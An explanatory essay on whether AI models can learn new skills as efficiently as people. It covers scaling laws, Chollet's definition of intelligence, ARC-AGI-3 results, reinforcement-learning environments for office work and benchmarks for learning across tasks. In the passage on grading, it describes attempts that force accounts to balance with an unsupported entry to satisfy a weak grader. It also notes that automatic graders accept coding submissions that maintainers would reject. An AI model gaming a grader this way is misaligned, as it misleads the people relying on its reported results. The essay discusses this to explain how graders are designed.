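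The calculation does apply the formula far outside the range of the original experiments. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), these used models with 70 million to 16 billion weights and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, whereas the calculation assumes a brain-sized network that reads 200 million words. Such a network is also extremely unbalanced, with a huge number of weights and little data, and Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla formula makes its largest errors on unbalanced models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions also get worse as the training runs being predicted get larger relative to those used to fit it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) defends the original paper's advice on balancing model size and data, but Patel's calculation depends on what happens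 when they are far out of balance.

The formula also describes only how well a model predicts text, which language models already do better than people, and not how well it learns new tasks. A slightly lower loss might make a model much quicker at learning new tasks, and a larger model could then gain far more than a factor of 8.5 in the learning that matters for work. Nothing in the formula suggests that this would happen.

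The formula also assumes that the training method stays the same. Training on a data set up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on the same total amount of new text. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, a model learns how related documents differ and then writes new ones on the same subjects. This gave up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. In another experiment, training on 160 million tokens of artificial patterns prepared a model for language better than training on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. These gains are useful and may combine, but each is small compared with the gap in the table. Patel is probably right that people are on a different scaling curve, but his calculation doesn't show how hard it would be to move a machine onto that curve.

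### Learning one more skill after an education

For learning a job, the fairest comparison may be between an educated person and a model that has finished its training. Given the manual for an unfamiliar programming tool, such a model can often use the tool correctly after one reading. It can also pick up a new notation from a single example, or follow a company's coding conventions within a session. In these cases the model needs about as few examples as a person does, even if it forgets them when the session ends.

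Patel thinks people still learn from less data when a skill is harder to pick up from the context. He argues that an educated person does not need 100 professors to learn another programming language, whereas developers hire hundreds of specialists to teach a model a single professional skill. The specialists write sample answers and marking schemes. During reinforcement learning, the model may then attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, gaining little information from each attempt, while a student might attempt it once or twice.

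This is his best reply to the corrections about evolution and childhood, because by this stage the model has also had prior training. But the amount of data developers buy is a poor measure of how much a model needs, because a company with millions of customers will pay for thousands of extra examples to remove an occasional error. Patel cites no experiment that compares humans and models on a new skill, and a programming language is an awkward example because a model can read the manual.

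Learning to recognise cells on the biologist's slides would be a better test. A laboratory could show the same labelled slides to a trained model and a new assistant, and count how many each needed to learn the task. The laboratory should let the model learn both in context and by fine-tuning. An employer would learn much more from the result than from the number of words each had read beforehand.

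### Computing in place of examples

EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 need fewer examples partly because they do more computing on each one. The brain may do this as well. Greenblatt estimates that it performs 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. If about two thirds of them take place by adulthood, the brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations for each of Patel's 200 million words. By the 6*ND* rule, training a five-trillion-weight model takes 3 × 10¹³ operations per token if every weight is active, and training Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, took about 4 × 10¹¹. On these figures, the brain does over 30 times as much computing per word as the larger model does per token, and over 2,000 times as much as Chinchilla.

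The estimate for the brain is very uncertain, and much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with language. But it makes sense that developers have used more text and less computing per page than people do. They have had plenty of text and limited computing, so training on another page was usually a better use of computing than training more thoroughly on the last one. People don't have that option, because nobody can read the whole internet in one childhood. As good text runs short, developers will have more reason to use more computing on each page.

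Byrnes and the critic who gave the 60% estimate also disagree about how much computing training would take. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, saving computing as well as data. The critic expects training to take at least 1,000 times as much computing as the best such card can supply, because most known ways to learn from fewer examples use more computing. Evidence from existing programs supports the critic, but it doesn't rule out a more efficient algorithm that nobody has found.

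Extra computation helps most when a learner can accurately simulate the consequences of its actions. An Atari game is simple enough for that. But the building firm's bookkeeper could review the firm's 12 finished jobs all night and still not find out why one foreman's estimates were too high. It would have to check the delivery notes or ask someone on the site.

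## If intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills, are frozen models intelligent?

Patel described sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence, and the AI researcher François Chollet gave a more exact version in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skills over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the tasks required it to generalise. Chollet objected to tests of a single task that developers know in advance, such as chess. Developers can reach almost any score on these by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, so the score is weak evidence of how the system would handle a different task.

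Leaving out some weighting and averaging, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is how well the system performs once it has learned. Difficulty, from 0 to 1, measures how much the test requires beyond what the system's starting state or the simplest solution to the practice problems would provide. Prior knowledge and experience include only information relevant to the task, so knowing Roman history barely lowers a system's intelligence score when it learns a card game.

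Suppose two programs both learn a new card game perfectly, for a skill of 1. The first starts with 10% of the relevant information, gains 40% from practice, and faces a difficulty of 0.6, so its result is 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.4), or 1.2. The second program's developers have already trained it on hundreds of similar games. It starts with 80%, gains 10% from practice, and faces a difficulty of 0.1, so its result is 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11. The second program needed a quarter as much practice, but the game adds less than a tenth as much to its intelligence.

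### Performance across many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a different definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

intelligence = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ)

*V*(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, up to a maximum of 1. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very badly because it can do only one complicated thing. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

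This formula does not divide by knowledge or practice, so a program with good moves stored for a thousand games would get credit for all of them. Under Chollet's definition, it would get very little credit. But no program can store moves for every possible environment, so a high scorer has to learn, and it has to learn quickly because bad early moves reduce its reward.

Legg and Hutter define an agent as a fixed rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen and done. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, learns because its history gets longer, while its rule stays the same. A frozen model with its whole history in its context window would be the same kind of agent, though its rule would be far worse and its window limited.

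### Whether learning within a session counts

Chollet's definition seems to count heavily against frozen models:

1. Intelligence is efficiency at acquiring new skills.
2. A frozen model acquires no new skills while it is in use.
3. A frozen model therefore has skill but little or no intelligence.

Some of Chollet's terms support this. He distinguishes the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces, which he describes as a frozen version of the system's ability at one task. When developers train a network to play a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. By analogy, OpenAI's training process would be the intelligent system behind ChatGPT, and the model customers use would be only the skill program it produced.

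The second premise is the weak one, because it assumes that a skill has to be stored in the weights. Chollet's formal system consists of two fixed procedures, one that produces skill programs and one that processes feedback, plus a state that changes with experience. The definition does not require that state to be a set of weights. In a language model, the frozen weights could supply the fixed procedures and the context could be the changing state. His example of a network trained for one game does not fit a model that can learn another game after release.

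Suppose a model learns an unfamiliar card game over 20 hands, plays it well for an hour and has to learn it again in a new session the next day. Under Chollet's definition as written, the model still acquired a skill, and forgetting it carries no penalty. For simplicity, he resets the system to its starting state before each new task, though he says the framework could be extended to lifelong learning. The model counts as more intelligent the fewer hands it needed and the less its training had already taught it about similar games.

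A frozen model may be intelligent and still be unable to learn a job, much like a person with severe amnesia. Henry Molaison lost nearly all his ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, but he could still hold a conversation, and he scored above average on intelligence tests. It would be odd to say that the operation had removed his intelligence, but he could not have taken on a new job that depended on remembering what happened last week.

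The comparison is not exact. Like other people with this kind of amnesia, Molaison could still learn some lasting physical skills, and he had learned to speak from far fewer words than a model needs. But a model can hold much more in its context than he could keep in mind. These differences affect how much each could learn, but they do not show that learning has to last to count.

Others reject the first premise. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) separates the useful structure a system already has from its efficiency in adding more, measured per unit of energy. A deployed system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency of this kind, but "not zero intelligence". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we mean by the word. Both are probably right about ordinary usage, but Chollet wanted a definition that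 would lead to better tests, and did not claim that his was the one true definition.

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

His own test, ARC-AGI-1, appeared with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. Test-time training, which changes a model's weights while it works on a puzzle, then did much better. But frozen models also improved sharply once developers trained them to reason at length before answering.

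In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keyboard keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Unlike the game that Dubey and colleagues used, these games contain no keys, ladders or other familiar objects. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

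The score for a level compares the player's number of moves with that of a typical successful person on a first attempt:

(human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the person needed 10 moves and the model needs 20, the model scores 25%. At 50 moves it would score 4%, and the official test stops there. Later levels count for more, and thinking between moves doesn't affect the score. The score therefore measures how much a player had to interact with the game, which is close to what Chollet means by experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn.

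Frozen models improved very quickly in 2026:

| Model | Date | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and keeps between moves. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the harnesses were different. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%.

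ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%. If that is roughly right, Astra probably beat the average person even with the standard harness.

### Where Astra did its learning

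ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores 37 points apart for Astra in two setups. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The weights were the same in both setups, so the gap came from what the model could carry forward.

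OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in July. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. Rather like Molaison, Sol had a written record of what it had done but no memory of why. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in explaining away a low score, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the explanation.

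These results are good evidence against the second premise. If the models had only been using skills stored in their weights, losing their earlier reasoning should have hurt them much less. Some of the damage may have come from losing track of a plan, which hurts even a player who knows the rules. But Astra wrote down rules as well as plans, using a compact shorthand of its own to describe the objects in each game and how they interacted. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it succeeded.

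### Practice on similar games

Chollet's formula divides by prior knowledge as well as experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score accounts only for experience. So a high score could come from a very efficient learner or from a less efficient one that had practised on thousands of similar games.

ARC Prize believes something like the second happened with its earlier puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles assign those colours to those digits, but the prompt contained only the digits and did not mention ARC.

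ARC-AGI-3's designers made the private games different from the public ones and checked whether one short program could solve two games, which would suggest that both were too alike. These precautions make it unlikely that Astra's score came from memorised solutions. They do not rule out extensive practice on invented games of the same general kind, and outsiders cannot check what a laboratory used in training.

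Learning that builds on such practice would still be real learning, and people also bring years of play to a new game. But how much this matters depends on how widely the improvement applies, and a gain can be narrow. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game and stayed at 0% on another. This objection applies less to the Provider Adapter, because its features were not made for games. But if Astra's training included a great many similar games, its score would be a poor guide to how quickly it could learn a building firm's accounts.

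### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling the model a meaningful step forward in how efficiently it learns new environments. But the foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop said in September that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

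The reason is the narrow range of the test. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests based on Chollet's definition may end up measuring aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The games are also short. People who finished one typically took about eight minutes, so success is weak evidence that a model could keep improving over six months. The test also doesn't require a model to use in one game what it learned in another.

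### The argument from frozen skills

In late 2025, some sceptics of early AGI argued that frozen skills are not general intelligence. One of their examples was AlphaStar, which first imitated human games of StarCraft II and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar needed over 2,500 times as much. Some players suspected that its win rate levelled off because top opponents met it repeatedly and learned to beat it, while it could not adjust to them.

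These sceptics thought that having a skill includes adapting when circumstances change. Like Patel, they also thought that updating the weights during use would not help much if the model still needed far more examples than a person. This is a stronger argument than the one that relies only on the weights being frozen.

AlphaStar is a poor guide to current language models, though. Its 60,000 years measure how slowly the training process learned, whereas Astra could learn unfamiliar games quickly once trained, however much training that took. A language model can also read an account of its last defeat before the next match, which AlphaStar could not do. The sceptics' argument still has force where a change is too large or too hard to describe for the model to handle in context.

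*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, written before Astra's release, takes a more moderate position. It suggests that models have plenty of crystallised intelligence (knowledge and skill a mind already has) but much less fluid intelligence (the ability to deal with something new). Its author gives only about a 20% chance that this will seriously slow progress compared with leading forecasts. A commenter adds that training may also give models general habits for exploring new situations, which would make the distinction less sharp.

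Another commenter points out that fluid intelligence matters far more to a mind that cannot remember its solutions, because it must solve the same problem every time. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $20 per game. If Astra played the same game the next day with nothing saved, it would have to repeat the exploration, which would cost money again. Saving its notes should avoid most of that cost when the rules of a game fit on a page.

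## Whether training for every occupation can replace learning on the job

A model would have less to learn on the job if it had practised the same kind of work before release. AI developers therefore build or buy RL environments, simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks and a scorer marks the results. If they did this for every occupation, a frozen model could start any job with much of the skill that people gain over years of doing it, except what is specific to one employer.

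### How a model practises office work

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's FAQ on RL environments. They define an environment as the actions a model can take and the software that responds to them. A task adds an instruction and a grader, which is a program or another model that scores the result. One copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks.

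For office work, the software is often an imitation of a real product such as Excel or Slack, filled with invented records. Engineers usually package it in a container, a bundle of software and data that they can copy and restart. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, a toolkit for building environments, includes a reset command. The model can therefore start every attempt with the same records.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test for AI agents, includes a task about costs that a firm has paid on its clients' behalf. Without being told which files to open, the agent has to compare the firm's list of these advances with its main accounts and find any cost recorded in the wrong place. Suppose a law firm's list adds up to $48,200, but its main accounts show $46,750. The accounts are $1,450 lower because someone recorded an expert witness's $1,500 fee as the firm's own expense and charged $50 of office photocopying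 to a client.

An accountant who writes the scoring rules might list five criteria:

1. The answer gives the difference as $1,450.
2. It finds the misplaced fee.
3. It finds the photocopying.
4. It makes the two corrections that bring the main accounts to $48,200.
5. It proposes no entry without a document to support it.

The developer then has the model try the task 16 times, each time in a separate copy of the firm. Suppose four attempts meet all five criteria, eight find only the fee and meet three, and four just add a $1,450 balancing entry and meet one. Their scores are 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and the average across all 16 attempts is 0.6. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares each attempt with the group's average. Training makes the choices in the four best attempts more likely (+0.4) and those in the four worst less likely (−0.4), while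 the other eight have no effect. If all 16 had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from them.

A grader that checked only whether the two totals agreed would have the same flaw as the bookkeeper that treated balanced books as success. It would have given full marks to the four attempts that forced the totals to agree and none to the eight that found a real mistake. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that an environment's most important quality is resistance to this kind of cheating. A grader also has to check that the agent has not damaged anything else. *Anchor* (2026), for example, describes ERP-Bench, which uses the business software Odoo and checks that agents leave unrelated records alone.

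*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment from the data supplier Surge AI in which experts in the field write both the tasks and the grading criteria, and a language model applies the criteria to each attempt. In accounting, the task writers also have to choose between acceptable methods. *FinBalance* (2026) fixes the accounting policies and tax assumptions in advance so that each problem has one right answer. A real firm has made such choices too, but often nobody has written them down, so a new bookkeeper has to find out what they are.

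### The case for training once and deploying everywhere

In *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, Patel's interview with Bricken and Douglas, Bricken thought that enough data could automate white-collar work even without better algorithms, and that collecting it would pay even if developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas described a choice between paying people to prepare careful lessons and paying for computing so that the model can keep trying until it succeeds. He also pointed out that some long tasks are easier to judge than short ones. For example, it is easier to tell whether a business made money than whether one sentence of its business plan is good.

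The start-up Mechanize pursues this approach commercially. Its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), pointed out at its launch that American workers earn around $18 trillion a year in total. According to *You Better Mechanize*, its backers include Douglas and Patel, so Patel has invested in the approach he criticises.

Mechanize accepts that reinforcement learning tends to make models good at the tasks they practised and not much else. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, call this "essentially a data problem, not an algorithms problem". They would first train the model on recordings of professionals at work, so that it succeeds at least sometimes, and then let it practise in environments. Mechanize expects practice in thousands of varied environments to let models adapt quickly to new tasks, just as training on varied text enabled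 GPT-3 to learn in context.

Training models for every occupation would take far more practice than they had in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) estimate that using as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would require tasks equal to about 10,000 years of human work. They propose creating many of these tasks by having models rebuild existing software, because a program can check whether the new version behaves like the original.

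Erdil and colleagues also think that sufficiently rich environments will teach models to learn from their own successes and failures at work. If so, training for many occupations would produce on-the-job learning rather than replace it. Not all of them expect this soon, and Erdil told Patel that a remote worker able to do literally everything might arrive around 2045. The founders doubt that rebuilding software would make a model good at management.

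### What the practice costs

Most public price figures come from Barber and Denain's interviews, many of them with people who sell environments. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a detailed copy of a product like Slack about $300,000. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. Suppliers include specialist start-ups and older data companies such as Surge, Mercor and Turing. Laboratories also build their own environments, partly to keep their priorities secret.

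In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026 was about $19 billion, so even a budget of this size would be small next to the cost of computing.

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the cost of the compute used to train a model on one task. If the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the compute costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. They conclude that buying cheap tasks wastes more money on compute than it saves. Their company sells expensive tasks, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The $15 is a price charged to customers, and a laboratory's own costs are presumably lower.

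Even at these prices, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Suppose a laboratory wants 1,000 tasks for each of 500 office occupations. If each task costs $2,000 to buy and $2,400 to train on, the total is $2.2 billion, or about 0.012% of a year's American wages. Even 100 times as many tasks would cost only 1.2% of those wages. Finding enough good tasks would be harder. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was not. AI may help, since Mechanize already uses it to automate part of the process.

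By contrast, creating a hundred tasks based on a single construction firm's suppliers, foremen and unwritten habits would cost $440,000, several times a bookkeeper's annual salary.

### Patel's dilemma

Patel thinks that teaching models every skill in advance is a reason to expect AGI later. In December 2025 he argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't. People do not have to rehearse every program they might one day use. He quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the approach to expert systems, an older kind of AI for which specialists wrote down their reasoning as rules, whereas now they write thousands of worked examples. Patel's objection about the macrophages also applies, since general examples would not cover the way one laboratory prepares its slides.

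The first half of the dilemma is too strong, because a skill that millions of customers need is cheaper to teach once than repeatedly. Patel grants this for browsers and terminals. If copies of a model pooled what they learned, the first few could learn Excel at work and pass it on to the rest, but they would make their mistakes in real accounts. A model that practises on a copied payroll system can make mistakes without affecting anyone's pay. Pilots train in simulators for the same reason, although they also learn from flying. Laboratories replace their models every few months, so a training environment could recoup its cost before a better way of learning arrived.

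The second half depends on what AGI means. Patel means a system that could automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and he thinks most jobs need a lot of company-specific skill. If he is right, and notes cannot supply that skill, his conclusion follows for AGI in this sense. A model that had practised the parts of every office job that are the same across companies could still have very large economic effects.

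The dilemma also leaves out Mechanize's claim that models will learn how to learn by practising in many environments. GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly, which might be an early example, but outsiders do not know what it had practised. If Mechanize is right, a laboratory could expect on-the-job learning soon and still have good reason to buy environments now.

### Tasks a model can repeat from the same start

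By June 2026 Patel had a more specific objection. Developers need tasks that they can check, but they also need what he calls "grindable" tasks, which a model can attempt thousands of times from an identical start. The two do not always go together:

| | Repeatable from the same start | Happens once |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Fixing a bug, reconciling a copied set of accounts | Winning a court case, buying something on a live website |
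| **Hard to check** | Writing a moving essay | Improving morale in a department |

Patel uses the distinction to explain why computer use improved more slowly than coding, even though it is easy to check whether a task such as placing an order succeeded. A thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of a program, but Amazon would block a thousand bots repeatedly using its checkout. Developers can build an imitation shop, but this takes a lot of labour, and one researcher told Barber and Denain that many such imitations are too buggy to be useful. Patel also mentions other causes, including a shortage of good visual training data.

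Scores on computer use now depend heavily on the length of the task. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld, whose tasks take people about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 longer tasks, with a median length of about 1.6 hours. To submit an expense claim in one of them, the agent has to find the right amount in a mess of receipts, check email and bank records, and react to a message that arrives partway through.

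On this newer test, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full. Its score was 54.8% when partly correct tasks also earned credit, which means the tasks it didn't complete averaged about 43%. To an employer, a task done 43% right is worth less than 43% of a finished one, because someone still has to work out which parts are wrong. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) reports 75.7% for the newer Claude Opus 5, but it uses different tasks, so that score can't be compared directly with the 20.6%.

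The agents in OSWorld 2.0 forgot instructions, missed new messages and guessed when they should have asked the user, but they rarely had trouble with clicking, typing or code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Models could practise better habits on better copies of websites, but the copies alone would not be enough. OSWorld 2.0 runs on 31 imitation web services, and Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) describes environments for training computer-use agents that emphasise realism more than number. Patel expects models to get much better at using computers once they can write faithful copies of applications themselves.

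He does not expect the same for starting a company or winning an election. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) gives a reason why better simulation may not help. Customers often reveal what they want only when someone offers them something, so the information does not exist until the product is on sale. A simulated customer has only the preferences that its designer or a model gave it. Cotra and Narayanan discuss a related difficulty in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Agents need to fail under real conditions, and people may not want to be affected by those failures.

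This is a good argument against training a model in a data centre to do the whole job of an entrepreneur or trial lawyer. It is weaker against training a model to do most of what lawyers do in a week. Even if nobody can rerun a trial, a model can practise legal research and drafting thousands of times on old documents.

### How much a model learns from a pass or a fail

Repetition takes more compute as tasks get longer, because a model may work for hours and learn only whether it succeeded. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares this with pretraining. Identifying one token from a typical vocabulary takes about 16 bits of information, but late in pretraining a model can already predict much of the text, so each new token provides only about 3 bits.

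A pass-or-fail result tells the model at most one bit, however long the attempt. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected information is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 bit when *p* is 50%, but only 0.14 bits when *p* is 2%, which is around the lowest success rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted from a task. Ord roughly estimates that a model generates a million tokens on a software task that takes people about an hour and a half. Training on such tasks therefore yields at most one bit per million tokens, while pretraining yields about three million bits from the same number of tokens. At the $15 per million tokens that Erdil and colleagues use, each bit from training on these tasks costs at least $15.

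Partial credit helps, but not much. With the law firm's five criteria, a score can take six values, so it conveys at most log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits. A reconciliation task in *OfficeTown* (2026) has 13 criteria. If they counted equally, the total could take 14 values and convey at most 3.8 bits, while 13 separate marks would convey at most 13 bits. Feedback on every token, as in the self-distillation method that Patel favours, could close much more of the gap if the teacher's feedback adds useful information.

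A learned judge could also read the whole attempt and identify the entry where the bookkeeper went wrong, much as a manager would. But the judge may accept poor work. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a coding test.

The most important reply, which Ord raises, is that some bits are more valuable than others. It is nearly always worth knowing whether an approach worked, but rarely worth knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. A pretrained model also starts out knowing a lot about most office tasks. Douglas told Patel that a single example can be enough to get a model to go back and try another approach, because the example only has to bring out an ability the model already has. A few bits may therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal, and the success of coding agents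 suggests that they do.

Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but adds little elsewhere, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had specifically chosen. Training DeepMind's early Atari agents on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. But those agents had no pretraining on human text, and today's models may transfer more of what they learn because they start with so much general knowledge.

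### Whether practice carries over to other work

Mehta and colleagues tested this by training GLM 4.6, an open model, on 1,000 customer support tasks at a fictional computer parts shop. The shop had more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and other items. After training, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 tasks it had not seen, up from 25.4%. It also improved on tests from other organisations, by 4.5 percentage points on calling software functions, 7.4 on retail customer service and 6.8 on long tasks across 32 applications.

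The retail test is close to the job the model had practised, so the third gain is more impressive. Some lessons could plausibly carry over to other occupations. In the same environment, GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, but the search tool returned at most ten results and the model treated the first ten as the full list. A model that learned to request the remaining results would also do better at bookkeeping. But none of the outside tests measured performance in a different occupation. Surge AI also sells environments, so it has an interest in showing that they teach general skills.

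Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had still seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning would produce more than piecemeal progress. That seems too dismissive of gains like these, though they are far from showing that a model trained on some occupations can do the others.

The evidence on longer tasks is mixed. In OSWorld 2.0, full completion fell towards zero on the longest workflows, though partial scores stayed high. A 1.6-hour task is about 48 times as long as a two-minute one. If it consisted of 48 short tasks, each with an independent 83.5% chance of success, a model would complete about 0.02% of such tasks, but Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%. The comparison is crude, because failures on short tests cluster on a few hard tasks and agents can sometimes recover from mistakes. Still, the drop from 83.5% to 20.6% does not mean that skill at short tasks is useless for long ones.

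A better test would leave out a whole occupation. A developer could train one model on tasks from 50 office jobs, excluding payroll, train another on the same number of tasks, including payroll, and then compare the two on payroll. If the first did nearly as well, developers would not need to train for every occupation separately. Laboratories could run this experiment, but they keep most of their training tasks secret, so when a new model is good at payroll, outsiders cannot tell whether the skill carried over from other work or the laboratory had bought payroll tasks.

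## What tests of learning across tasks show

Testing a model on an occupation left out of its training would show whether that training carries over to other work, but not whether the model keeps learning on the job. Most benchmarks score a model on one task at a time and save nothing between tasks, so the model can't use what it learned from one task on the next. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) makes this criticism of several well-known tests, which measure whether an agent can solve a new task but not whether it can turn past experience into a reusable procedure.

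In the alternative design, the agent works through a sequence of related tasks and keeps its notes, history or changed weights from one to the next. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) requires the tasks to share some hidden structure that a model could not know from its training. Early tasks must give clues to this structure, and the agent must start well below the best possible score. A sequence of old test questions would not be enough, because a capable model could answer each one without learning anything from the others.

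### Gain over a fresh start

A rising score does not prove that an agent is learning, because the later tasks may simply be easier. The solution is to run the same agent on the same tasks a second time, wiping its memory before each one. Suppose an AI bookkeeper processes four batches of invoices and gets a score out of 100 for each. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Batch | Keeping its memory | Starting fresh | Gain |
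|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 56 | 48 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 28 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 44 | 20 |

The bookkeeper's score fell on the third batch because those invoices were harder. Without its memory it would have scored only 28, so its experience helped more on this batch than on the second. On average it scored 52 with its memory and 40 without. Asawa and colleagues divide the difference by the room for improvement:

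normalised gain = (average with memory − average starting fresh) ÷ (maximum − average starting fresh)

In this example, the gain is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. A stronger model might average 80 starting fresh and 82 with memory. An employer would prefer the stronger model's work, but its gain would be only 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

### Learning an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench* has six sequences of tasks, which two or three experts in each field checked for realism. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the percentage of those queries it leaves unused. If it needs 12 queries for an early question and three for a later one, its score rises from 20% to 80%. Halfway through,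 the database's table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned is now wrong.

In another sequence, the agent reads 90 radio scans and maps which frequencies are in use, including those of transmitters that are silent at the time. In the others, the agent predicts sales, draws conclusions from disease studies, works in an unfamiliar codebase and plays poker against opponents whose strategies it can work out.

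Asawa and colleagues tested five models, none released later than April 2026, and ran most set-ups five times. They tried several ways of keeping experience, all of which left the weights frozen. These were the normalised gains for the two models they tested most widely:

| How the agent kept its experience | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in its context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
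| Coding agent that condenses long histories | 23.9% (Claude Code) | 14.6% (Codex) |
| Notepad that the model edits itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten relevant memories at each step | — | 20.2% |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | — | 8.6% |

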